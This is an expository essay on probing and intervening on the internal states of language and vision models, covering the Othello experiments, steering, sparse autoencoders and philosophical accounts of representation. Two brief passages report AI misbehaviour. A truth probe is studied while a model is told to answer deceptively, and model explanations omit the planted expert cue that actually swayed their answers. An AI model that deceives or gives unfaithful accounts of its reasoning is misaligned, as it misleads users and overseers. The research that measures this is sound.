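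The researchers tested versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions each. The questions were about people's spouses, books' authors, musicians' record labels and products' makers. For each question, the researchers randomly sampled 1,000 answers from the model and used another language model to judge which were correct. If the reference answer wasn't in the sample, they added it.

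The probe did better than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40 per cent higher than that of the best external score, as it would be if the two were 0.70 and 0.50. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one although the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2 per cent on a stricter count, which included only questions where the model had produced no correct answer in any wording and gave the reference answer a probability below 1 per cent.

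One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
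| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The two correct and four incorrect answers form eight correct-incorrect pairs, and the probe ranks every pair correctly. Gekhman and colleagues say that here the model encodes the fact but fails to express it. However, the probe is meant to output the probability that an answer is correct, and its output is below 0.5 for all six. Someone using the probe to judge each answer separately would probably have rejected "Volvo Buses". As with the catlike scores, a correct ranking doesn't require a correct judgment about any single item.

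### Whether the model or the probe holds the difference

The probe can't have learned the answers from its own training. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions and took steps to keep the test facts out of them. Training on half as many questions gave nearly the same result, so the probe doesn't seem to have accumulated facts. If the probe relied on knowledge of who makes the bus, that knowledge came from the model.

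But the right answer might be recognisable without such knowledge. In the Volvo example, choosing answers that repeat a word from the question would also score 8 out of 8. A probe could also have learned to prefer the style of a database. Every correct answer in its training set matched the database's wording, as did the reference answers the researchers added to the test, whereas the incorrect answers were in the model's own words.

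Villuri and colleagues give some reason to take this possibility seriously. In question-answering experiments where the model writes its own answers, they found that ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes on the hidden states. To check whether this explains the results in *Inside-Out*, a researcher could train a classifier on the same questions using only the text of the answers. If it achieved a similar K, the probe's advantage wouldn't be evidence of hidden knowledge.

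A different explanation fits the model that always said "yes". A language model gives every possible next word a score, and its answer depends on which is highest. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the score for "no" from the score for "yes". Without a probe, this difference was larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones 89 per cent of the time. But it was always positive, and on average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point where the answer would have changed. Moving that point to a value chosen using other patterns of argument raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect. In a larger model from the same family, the probe was right about 99 per cent of the time and the score difference about 98.

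So most of the information that seemed hidden was already in the model's output scores, and an extreme criterion kept it out of the answers. This resembles the caution that may explain G.Y.'s denials, except that the model said yes too often. An extreme criterion doesn't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because one of their external scores was the probability that the model would call an answer correct. Moving the criterion doesn't change how that score ranks the answers, and the probe still ranked them better.

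Some probes succeed because of information that isn't specific to the model being probed. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model's internal states as it read a question, to predict whether it would answer correctly. Probes trained on other models' states generally predicted that model's success about as well. One reason is that some questions are hard for all models. The models' success or failure matched on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematical ones.

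To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own states then gave an advantage of about 5 per cent on factual questions and none on mathematics. This suggests that a model's states contain some information about whether it can recall a particular fact, but that much of what such probes detect is question difficulty. Difficulty can't account for the scores in *Inside-Out*, because K only compares answers to the same question.

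Even if all the information comes from the model, the probe supplies the weights that turn it into a score for correctness. Gekhman and colleagues chose those weights to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and the model itself need not compute the same weighted sum. Their result could show that the model's states differ between correct and incorrect answers, but it would take further evidence to show that any of those states has the function of indicating correctness.

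### Scores that mix two properties

A probe can separate two classes perfectly and still measure something besides the property that distinguishes them. Klein (2026) gives a simple proof in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let T be 1 if an input has the target property and 0 if it doesn't, and define N the same way for some other property. Suppose one probe's score is T and another's is T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1. The second probe gives every input with the target property a score of at least 1, and every other input a score of at most α, which is less than 1. So both probes rank every input with the target property above every input without it, even though the second probe's score also depends on N.

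For example, let T stand for being a cat, N for being small, and α be 0.5.

| Animal | T | T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|
| Small cat | 1 | 1.5 |
| Large cat | 1 | 1 |
| Small dog | 0 | 0.5 |
| Large dog | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.75 separates the cats from the dogs in both columns. The mixed score also passes the test with a large cat and a small dog, because it gives more weight to being a cat than to being small. To find out whether size has any influence, a researcher has to vary the size of the same cat and see whether the score changes.

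Klein did something similar with short biographies of surgeons and nurses. In the training data Klein selected, 90 per cent of the surgeons were men and 90 per cent of the nurses were women, close to the proportions in the full collection of biographies. Klein trained 70 linear probes to tell the two occupations apart from the states of the language model Qwen2.5-7B, using different layers and methods. The best probe was nearly perfect, and 65 of the 70 had accuracy statistically equivalent to it. A language model then rewrote the test biographies, changing only the person's first name, pronouns and other gendered words.

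Changing the gender moved the occupation score in all 65 probes, by between 9 and 42 per cent of the average distance between surgeons and nurses. Replacing neutral words with synonyms usually moved the scores very little. The model that wrote the edits and a second language model both checked them, and Klein counted only the edits that both models agreed had changed the gender and kept the occupation the same.

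The effect came mainly from the probes' training data. When Klein trained them on equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, changing the gender produced little net shift. Experiments with product reviews support this. Negative reviews use words like "not" more often than positive ones, whereas "I" and "my" are about equally common in both. When Klein selected training reviews so that either kind of word went with negative reviews 90 per cent of the time, adding or removing "I" and "my" moved the probes' scores at least as much as adding or removing "not". The probes had learned to link "I" and "my" with negative reviews, although that link existed only in the selected data.

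A mixed score is therefore weak evidence that the model itself mixes the two properties. The model may have separate states for occupation and gender that the probe adds together. But probes meant to measure opinions of the service in a set of restaurant reviews remained somewhat sensitive to opinions of the food, even after balanced training. Klein found that the directions for the two opinions in the model's states were similar, so part of that mixing may come from the model.

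Researchers can reduce the problem without editing any texts. When Klein chose among the probes by how well they handled female surgeons and male nurses, rather than by overall accuracy, the average shift fell from 22 to 13 per cent of the distance between the occupations, with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing the main directions for gender from the states before training the probes reduced the shift further. But both methods work only for properties the researcher has thought of and labelled.

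### Working out the rest from the choice

Forced choices make probe results harder to interpret. Suppose a player sees a cat and a dog and must point to the cat. A researcher records her internal state just before she points and trains a probe to predict which side the cat is on. If she nearly always points to the correct side, the probe may be detecting only the movement she has prepared. The probe could also appear to decode that the other animal is a dog, even if she never looked at it, because each pair has one cat and one dog. The researcher could separate the cat's position from the movement by asking her to point to the dog on half the trials.

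Sion (2026) ran into this problem in *Before the Choice* when investigating whether a language model represents the option it doesn't choose. Gemma-4-31B read a description of a branching path with two possible first moves, A and B. Each move led through a series of named places to a reward, and the model had to answer with the letter of the better move. Sion recorded the model's internal state just before it answered and used a probe to identify, from six candidates, the second place along the path it was about to reject.

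The descriptions came in pairs that differed in the rejected path, and the probe had to be right about both members of a pair. Guessing would succeed in about 1 in 36 pairs, or 2.8 per cent. In a test that Sion had planned in advance, the probe succeeded in 2.0 per cent of 293 pairs. A simple classifier succeeded in 19.5 per cent using the letter the model chose and seven features of the text, but none of the model's internal states. A probe that reached 15 per cent would therefore have beaten chance while still doing worse than this classifier.

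Sion then looked for the cause of the failure. The probe had to match the model's state with a vector for each place name, and these vectors came from the names in isolation. The probe couldn't even identify names that the description stated outright. When Sion instead used the model's states at the points where it processed each name, the probe identified the rejected place in both members of about 69 per cent of pairs.

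This result has a simpler explanation than the model representing the rejected path. Only two places in each description were two steps from the start, one on each path, so knowing which was on the chosen path was enough to infer that the other was on the rejected one. Sion built a control that made this inference, and it was right about both members of 82 per cent of pairs, more than the probe was.

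To rule out elimination, Sion redesigned the task so that the rejected path forked. One branch led to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the two descriptions in a pair swapped these roles. The model's choice and the two candidate places were the same in both descriptions. The model read the relevant mentions of those places before the lines that differed, so its states for those mentions were identical in both.

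In this design, a decoder that receives only the choice, the two candidates and the unchanged states must give the same answer for both descriptions. Since the right answers are different, it can be right about at most one, so its average accuracy can't exceed 0.5. If a probe does better, it must be using something that depends on the changed lines, such as the model's state just before it answers.

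The probe was right 52.1 per cent of the time, not significantly above 50 per cent. When the changed lines came before the place names, so that the states for the names could differ too, it was right 70.3 per cent of the time. Sion doesn't take this as evidence that the model had explored the rejected path, because the full description determines the answer and a system could work that answer out backwards from the reward.

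The redesign also required a different measure of success. A decoder that guesses independently about each description will get both right in a quarter of pairs. But a decoder with no information that always gives opposite answers to the two will get both right in half of them. Such a decoder would have met Sion's original standard for success in every simulated experiment. Before collecting the new data, Sion switched to scoring each description separately, so that chance was 50 per cent however the two guesses were related.

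### When a probe finds nothing

The 52.1 per cent doesn't show that the model had no state for the rejected path. Sion's first probe had failed because it couldn't match states to names, which has nothing to do with what the model represents. In the redesigned experiment, the probe was at first right only 47.9 per cent of the time about the rejected path. This wasn't good evidence that the information was absent, because the probe also failed Sion's positive control, a test of whether it could find information that the model almost certainly had. It picked out the first place on the chosen path from twelve candidates only 40 per cent of the time, far below the 80 per cent that Sion had required.

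Using a different layer raised the figure to 75 per cent, and adding training examples raised it to 89. The improved probe was also right 76 per cent of the time about where the chosen path led. Sion treated the probe's failure on the rejected path as informative only after these results. But the positive controls concerned the chosen path, and information about the rejected one could be in another form or at another point in the text. The result is also compatible with a small effect. Sion estimated that a further experiment with 600 sets of descriptions would detect a true advantage of two percentage points over chance only about 35 per cent of the time.

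A linear probe can also fail because the information isn't in a linear form, as happened with DINOv2's summaries of pictures of coloured shapes. Researchers can check for this by repeating the test with a non-linear probe. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a linear probe scored 0.96 on one model but only 0.56 on another trained differently. A non-linear probe scored 0.53 on the second model, so using a linear probe doesn't seem to explain the difference.

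A null result is more persuasive when the same method succeeds in a similar case. Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked a model whether the ant ended up at a certain position. For long routes, a probe ranked true positions above false ones only 58 per cent of the time, and the model's own output scores did so 54 per cent of the time. For short routes, the figures were 70 and 59 per cent. The probe could therefore detect this kind of information when the model had worked out at least part of the route. On the long routes, the model had most likely lost track of the ant.

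How much a null result counts against explicit representation depends on what "explicit" means. If it means linearly readable, as in visual neuroscience, the failure of a well-trained linear probe is direct evidence that the information isn't explicit in the states tested. The same failure is much weaker evidence against explicit representation in Dienes and Perner's sense, because a linear probe would also fail to find the count in the stock-keeping machine.

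Behaviour can also show that a probe has missed something. If a player reliably points to the cat among animals she has never seen before, something in her must vary with where the cat is. A probe that doesn't detect this was applied in the wrong place or designed for the wrong kind of pattern. Even a better probe might not find a separate state for each animal representing whether it is a cat, since the player could have chosen by comparing the animals.

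## Whether the system uses what can be decoded

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that a system's internal states contain information about a property. A car's paint fades over the years, so a probe could estimate the car's age from its colour, but nothing in the car uses that information. Many philosophers hold that a state represents a property only if the system uses the state as standing for that property.

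### Use as a condition on representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) applies this view to language models. On Harding's account, a pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Use matters because we attribute representations to systems to explain what they do. If a model correctly continues "The man with the children" with "waves" rather than "wave", we might say that it represents the subject as singular. That wouldn't explain its success if the model didn't use the information about number to choose the verb.

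Misrepresentation matters because we also want to explain failures. If a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, a researcher might suspect that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. She can test this by changing the model's internal state so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the model now classifies the sentence as grammatical. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. Dienes and Perner's definition allows for misrepresentation without a separate criterion, since a state whose function is to indicate cats is in error when a skunk triggers it.

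Ritchie and colleagues argue that brain activity represents information only if the brain uses it. They reject the "decoder's dictum", which says that if information can be decoded from neural activity, the activity represents it. They argue that this is false because we rarely know what information a classifier relies on. For example, neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond most to the same orientation form columns one or two millimetres wide. A brain scanner averages activity over cubes larger than that, so it shouldn't be able to detect the columns, yet classifiers can decode from the scans the tilt of the stripes a person is looking at. They may be using uneven sampling of the columns, irregularities in how the cortex maps the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the picture. The brain does represent orientation in this area, but the classifier may succeed for an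 unrelated reason.

Higher decoding accuracy doesn't show that the system uses the information. In one study, classifiers identified the direction of motion 86 per cent of the time from activity in the primary visual cortex, but only 65 per cent from activity in V5, the area that specialises in motion.

One might instead require the decoded information to predict behaviour. In 2007, Mark Williams and colleagues had people judge shapes and found that they could decode a shape's category from both early visual areas and the lateral occipital cortex, but from the lateral occipital cortex only on trials when people answered correctly. This suggests that people's answers depended on that area. Ritchie and colleagues accept this kind of result as evidence, but point out that information in one area can correlate with the information the brain uses without itself being used.

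Even if a system uses the information, a decoder can succeed while assuming the wrong format. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that used decimal features to decode numbers stored in binary. The decoding worked because the two formats correspond systematically, although nothing in the simulated system was decimal.

### How use is related to function

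Dienes and Perner already include use in what they mean by "function". In a later paper they follow the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who holds that a representation needs a producer and consumers. A bee produces a dance, and other bees consume it by flying where it directs them. They can do their job properly only if there is nectar there, so the content of the dance is that nectar is at that location. Dienes and Perner apply the same account to the weights of a neural network. Whatever uses the weights can do its job only if they match statistical regularities in the world, so the weights represent those regularities.

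*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise concludes that a representation's function depends on the later parts of the system that use it, as well as on what causes it.

Something can have an effect that isn't its function. A beating heart makes a sound that helps doctors diagnose illness, but the heart's function is to pump blood. Something can also keep its function without having its usual effect, as a fuel gauge does when the driver stops looking at it. To show that a state in a network has the function of indicating cats, a researcher needs evidence that the network's behaviour depends on the state, and some reason to think that training produced or kept the state because of that effect. In the pointing game, Dienes and Perner inferred the function of the player's cat state from her use of it in deciding where to point. The inference is reasonable if she learned to point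 that way because it worked.

### Removing, swapping and adding

Researchers can test whether behaviour depends on a state by changing the state. One way is to remove a direction that a probe has found. Write the network's state as a list of numbers h and the direction as a list v of length 1. The amount of h that lies along v is h·v, which we get by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. Removing the direction gives

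h′ = h − (h·v)v

For example, if h is (3, 1) and v is (0.8, 0.6), then h·v is 3 and h′ is (0.6, −0.8). Every input now has the value zero along v, so a probe that depends on that direction can't tell the inputs apart. The researcher then lets the network finish its computation from h′.

Removing information from a model is evidence that the model used it only if the effect is what we would expect from losing that information. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent after "The man with the children". If a researcher removes information about whether the subject is singular, the two should become about equally likely. Harding notes that if the model instead gave "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, this wouldn't be evidence that it had used the information, even if its predictions were worse.

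Removing a direction can have no effect because other directions carry the same information. Harding therefore requires an intervention to reduce the information available to every plausible probe. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues approximate this by training a probe, removing its direction, training another on what remains, and repeating until linear probes fail. Removing many directions could damage any network, so Yanai Elazar and colleagues compared the results with those of removing the same number of random directions. They found that a property could be easy to decode and still matter little to the task.

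A second method, swapping, doesn't require a probe. The researcher runs the network on two inputs and saves its states. She then reruns it on the first input, but replaces part of its state with the corresponding part from the second. If the network now gives its answer for the second input, the replaced part influences the answer. But the swap transfers everything in that part of the state, so it doesn't show which property changed the answer.

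The third method, often called steering, adds a direction v to h, giving h + sv, where s is the strength. Bertolazzi and colleagues used it with their validity direction. If the network uses v to indicate the property, a positive s should make it behave as though the property were present, and a negative s as though it were absent.

### Changing the board in an Othello network

A well-known series of experiments combined probes with interventions on networks that predict moves in the game Othello. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move from lists of legal moves such as "D3, C5". They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board,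 but the moves it predicted were almost always legal.

Li and colleagues trained probes to recover the contents of each square from the network's internal states. Non-linear probes were wrong about 2 per cent of the time, and linear ones about 20 per cent. To test whether the network used this information, they picked a disc and gradually adjusted the network's state until the probe classified the disc as the opposite colour. They then had the network predict the next move.

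Changing a disc's colour changes which moves are legal. When the researchers changed the state, the network's predictions fitted the altered board, averaging about 0.1 errors per board, compared with about 2.7 without the intervention. If the network had only learned which moves tend to follow which, we would expect its predictions to keep fitting the original game. The intervention also worked for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, so the network couldn't have memorised what to do on them.

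In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg discovered why the linear probes had done badly. The network's states indicate whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Black discs belong to that player on one turn and to the opponent on the next, so a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, a combination that a weighted sum can't capture. Linear probes did well once the researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", and adding the corresponding direction to the network's states changed the moves it predicted.

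These states are good candidates for explicit representations in Dienes and Perner's sense. They vary with the board, the network's moves depend on them in the way the rules require, and training rewarded the network for predicting legal moves.

### Readable states with no effect

In a vision model that counts shapes, some states are easy to decode but have no effect on the answer, while others are hard to decode but change it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained the model to count between one and ten black squares and rectangles, and it eventually made no errors. Like DINOv2, the model has a state for each patch of a picture and a summary state for the whole, which combines information from the patches and is used to produce the answer. Huang and Chang swapped states between pictures with different numbers of shapes, and trained linear probes to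 recover the count.

| State | Can a probe recover the count? | Does swapping change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch with a shape, middle layers | weakly | yes |
| Patch with a shape, final layers | yes, over 90% accurate | no |
| Summary, middle layers | yes, about 90% accurate | no |
| Summary, final layers | yes | yes |

The second row is easy to explain. By the final layers the model has apparently finished moving information from the patches to the summary, so changing a patch comes too late to matter. Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers the model is still adding information to the summary, which could override what they swapped in.

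The first row is more surprising. One picture contained a square and a rectangle, and another contained only the square. When Huang and Chang copied the middle-layer state of the square's patch from the first picture into the second, the model's answer changed from one to two. The patch contained the same square in both pictures, so its state must have included information about the rest of the scene.

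That information may not have been the count. When the original picture had four shapes and the other had only the rectangle, transferring the rectangle's state raised the answer from one to two, not four. The state may have indicated something like "there are others". This would also explain the weak probe results, because the probes had to identify the exact number out of ten, while the swap only had to move the answer from one to two. So the experiment shows that a state can affect the answer without containing precise information about the count, but not that the model used information the state lacked.

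### Steering that fails

Interventions can also have very different effects in models where decoding works about equally well. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied how four models represent facts such as "Paris is part of France" and "dolphins are cetaceans". For each category, they found a direction in the model's states. They measured decoding by how often the direction for the right category fitted an item's state best. To measure whether the model used these directions, they subtracted the direction for "part of France" from the state for "Paris", added the direction for "part of Germany", and checked whether the model now gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France" after "Paris is part of".

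| Subject | Llama 3.2 3B: decoding | Llama 3.2 3B: steering | Qwen3 14B: decoding | Qwen3 14B: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 76% | 63% | 76% | 55% |
| Research topics | 69% | 14% | 58% | 12% |
| People | 92% | 69% | 85% | 25% |
| Organisations | 96% | 75% | 90% | 46% |
| Organisms | 90% | 65% | 80% | 12% |

Sakata and colleagues tested only items that the models categorised correctly when asked. Qwen3 14B must therefore use some information about which group an organism belongs to, even though steering worked only 12 per cent of the time. The directions may capture only part of that information, or other states in the model may be enough to produce the original answer.

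Their standard for success was also fairly lenient, since "Germany" only had to become more likely than "France". In Llama 3.1 8B, the new category became the model's top choice in 31 per cent of cases, up from 1 per cent before the change. But altering only the category immediately above an item could also change the model's predictions about higher categories in ways that fitted the hierarchy, as it should if the model works out one from the other. It would be hard to get this result just by making a particular word more likely.

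Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a clearer failure when they tried to influence a model's bets. People tend to take more risks while a loss exists only on paper and fewer once they have settled it by paying, which economists call the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett used 756 pairs of descriptions to find a direction in Gemma 3 4B that separated settled outcomes from ones still on paper. The direction also separated new descriptions, including some written by another model.

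They then added the direction to the model's state as it answered 648 questions about how much to bet and how much risk to take. The median change was zero at every strength. The average bet rose by 7 Swiss francs when they pushed towards "settled" and by 12 when they pushed equally hard towards "on paper". If the model had been using the direction to decide how much to bet, the two pushes should have had opposite effects.

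After Walsh and Barkett controlled for differences between the prompts, such as their topic and the amounts of money involved, prompts whose states lay one standard deviation further towards "settled" went with bets that were 5 francs higher, which was not statistically significant. Without these controls, the difference was 84 francs and statistically significant, so a researcher who looked only at correlations might have reached a different conclusion.

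The failure may be evidence about this direction more than about the model's decisions. In a rough check, Walsh and Barkett asked the model directly whether each outcome was settled or on paper. It was right only 52 per cent of the time, and a strong push along this direction towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14 to 20 per cent. A direction with so little effect on the answers may not be how the model represents the distinction, if it represents it at all.

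### Separating a probe's features from the model's

A probe's direction can combine information the model uses with information it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) separated the two with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's state down into a few active "features" from a large set (here 16,384), each with its own direction. They studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer factual questions deceptively.

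Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only two features were in the top 16 of both lists, so they extended the lists until 16 features were on both. Removing those 16 from the model's state changed its answer to 13 per cent of statements, compared with 6 per cent for 16 features that ranked high only for the probe and 1 per cent for 16 random features. The features that ranked high only for the probe nevertheless had a much larger effect on the probe's output.

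The comparison favours the shared features, because Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly for their influence on the answer. When they ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed, to 12 per cent against 8.5 per cent. The result still shows that a feature can contribute a lot to a probe while having little effect on the model.

It is less clear that the features the model used were about truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. This consistent direction, which Tiwari and colleagues take as a sign of causal control, would also appear if the features only favoured the word "True", whatever the statement. Similarly, Bertolazzi and colleagues' directions for validity and plausibility may both have favoured approving answers.

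### Effects that belong to something else

The same part of a network's state can carry information about several properties. Harding describes a researcher who removes information about whether nouns are singular or plural and finds that the model no longer chooses the right verb. The change may also have scrambled the model's information about the sentence's structure without her noticing, and that could be the real cause. Harding proposes checking that probes for other properties still give nearly the same results after the change. But nobody can check every property, and when two properties always occur together in the training data, there may be no fact about which of them the state represents.

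Researchers often compare their chosen direction with a random one. In Sakata and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, steering succeeded 56 per cent of the time with the chosen directions and 0.14 per cent with random ones. This rules out that any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. But a random direction probably misses everything the model uses, including properties that merely accompany the one of interest.

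*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) used a stricter control. Several models answered multiple-choice questions, each of which began with a statement that an expert had chosen a particular option. That option was always wrong, but the statement made three of the models choose it 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The models' explanations of their answers seldom mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the explanations still depended on which option the expert had named.

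In one model, a direction predicted the named option very accurately, and intervening along it affected the explanation more than intervening along a random direction with similar geometry. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels for the named options and repeated the whole procedure for finding the direction. The new direction had no information about which option the expert had named, yet intervening along it produced 61 to 76 per cent of the original effect. Most of the effect therefore came from something other than the identity of the option. Eftekharizadeh points out that the explanations could still have depended on the expert's choice, because the model could have used that information in a form the experiment didn't test.

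### States the network never enters

An intervention can produce an effect through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described one way this can happen. Suppose part of a device's state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but nothing in the device depends on it. The second is 0 for every animal, but a negative value would make the device answer "dog". The device normally tells cats from dogs using a different part of its state.

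A cat's state is (1, 0) and a dog's is (−1, 0). A researcher trains a probe that adds the two numbers, which separates cats from dogs perfectly. She then moves a cat's state along the probe's direction until the probe's output matches a dog's, subtracting 1 from each number to get (0, −1). The second number is below zero, so the device answers "dog". The researcher has found a direction that predicts the animal and controls the answer, but the device never uses that direction. If she had replaced both of the cat's numbers with the dog's, giving (−1, 0), the answer wouldn't have changed.

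Researchers can look for signs that they have pushed a network too far. Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still answered either "True" or "False", and that removing the shared features changed the length of its state by only about 6 per cent. In Walsh and Barkett's experiment, the model often failed to give the two numbers requested, and only about 480 of the 648 prompts gave usable comparisons at each strength. But normal-looking answers don't guarantee that the network hasn't been pushed too far, since the device in the example also gives a normal answer.

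An unusual state can strengthen the evidence. The network's predictions for the impossible Othello boards followed the rules, even though the network had never encountered such boards. A hidden mechanism that happened to respond to the change would probably not produce the right legal moves for each altered board.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

Some researchers use causal abstraction to test for a whole algorithm rather than a single property. They propose steps that a network might be following and match each step to a part of the network's state. They then change the value of a step in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether their outputs still match.

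In 2025, Denis Sutter, Julian Minder, Thomas Hofmann and Tiago Pimentel proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, this test is trivial if the mapping can be of any kind, because a flexible enough non-linear mapping can match almost any network to almost any algorithm. In one experiment, they perfectly matched an algorithm for a language task to language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task.

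A mapping can make a proposed account of a network appear correct by doing part of the computation itself. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher proposes that it first adds a and b, and then adds c. Her mapping can decode all three numbers from the network's state and compute a + b itself. To set this sum to 7, the mapping can put the network into the state it has for the inputs 7, 0 and c. The network then outputs 7 + c, as she predicted. If the mapping computed b + c instead, the same method would appear to confirm that the network adds b and c first.

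This is the problem with powerful probes, applied to interventions. Allowing only linear mappings has the same drawback as allowing only linear probes, because the network may not store the information linearly. The Othello experiments are more convincing because they worked with linear directions as well as with a non-linear probe.

### What a successful intervention leaves open

Suppose a researcher finds that changing a state affects which animal a player points to but nothing else she has measured. The state might still mean "point left" rather than "the cat is on the left". As with a probe, she can find out which by asking the player to point to the dog instead. The same change should now move the player's finger in the opposite direction from before if the state represents the cat's position, and in the same direction if it represents the movement.

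The researcher can also intervene to find out whether the player classifies each animal or only compares them. If the player scores how catlike each animal is, the researcher could raise both scores by the same amount. A player who picks the animal with the higher score would make the same choice as before, but a player who relies on a separate alarm for each animal would have trouble choosing, because both alarms would now go off.

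Neither test shows that the player has attributed the property to an individual. An intervention that makes a model say "cat" when shown a picture shows that the model uses a state for the property, but a model in the naming game could do the same without any state for the particular animal. In Sakata and colleagues' experiment, the researchers themselves chose to change the state for "Paris". A prompt about both Paris and Rome would test attribution better. If the researchers changed only the state for "Paris" and the model's answers about Rome stayed the same, the model would have to be keeping track of which city the new category belonged to.

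Even then, the property and the individual might not have separate states. The Othello network has a direction for each square, which indicates whether the disc there is "mine" or "yours". Changing one disc doesn't change the rest of the board, so the network doesn't mix up its squares. But a state for "mine on D3" resembles the visual system's states for red on the left, which combine a property with a place. To show that the network represents the link itself, researchers would have to change which square a colour belongs to without changing the network's information about the colours or the squares. Feng and Steinhardt did this with people and cities by exchanging the tags that linked them.
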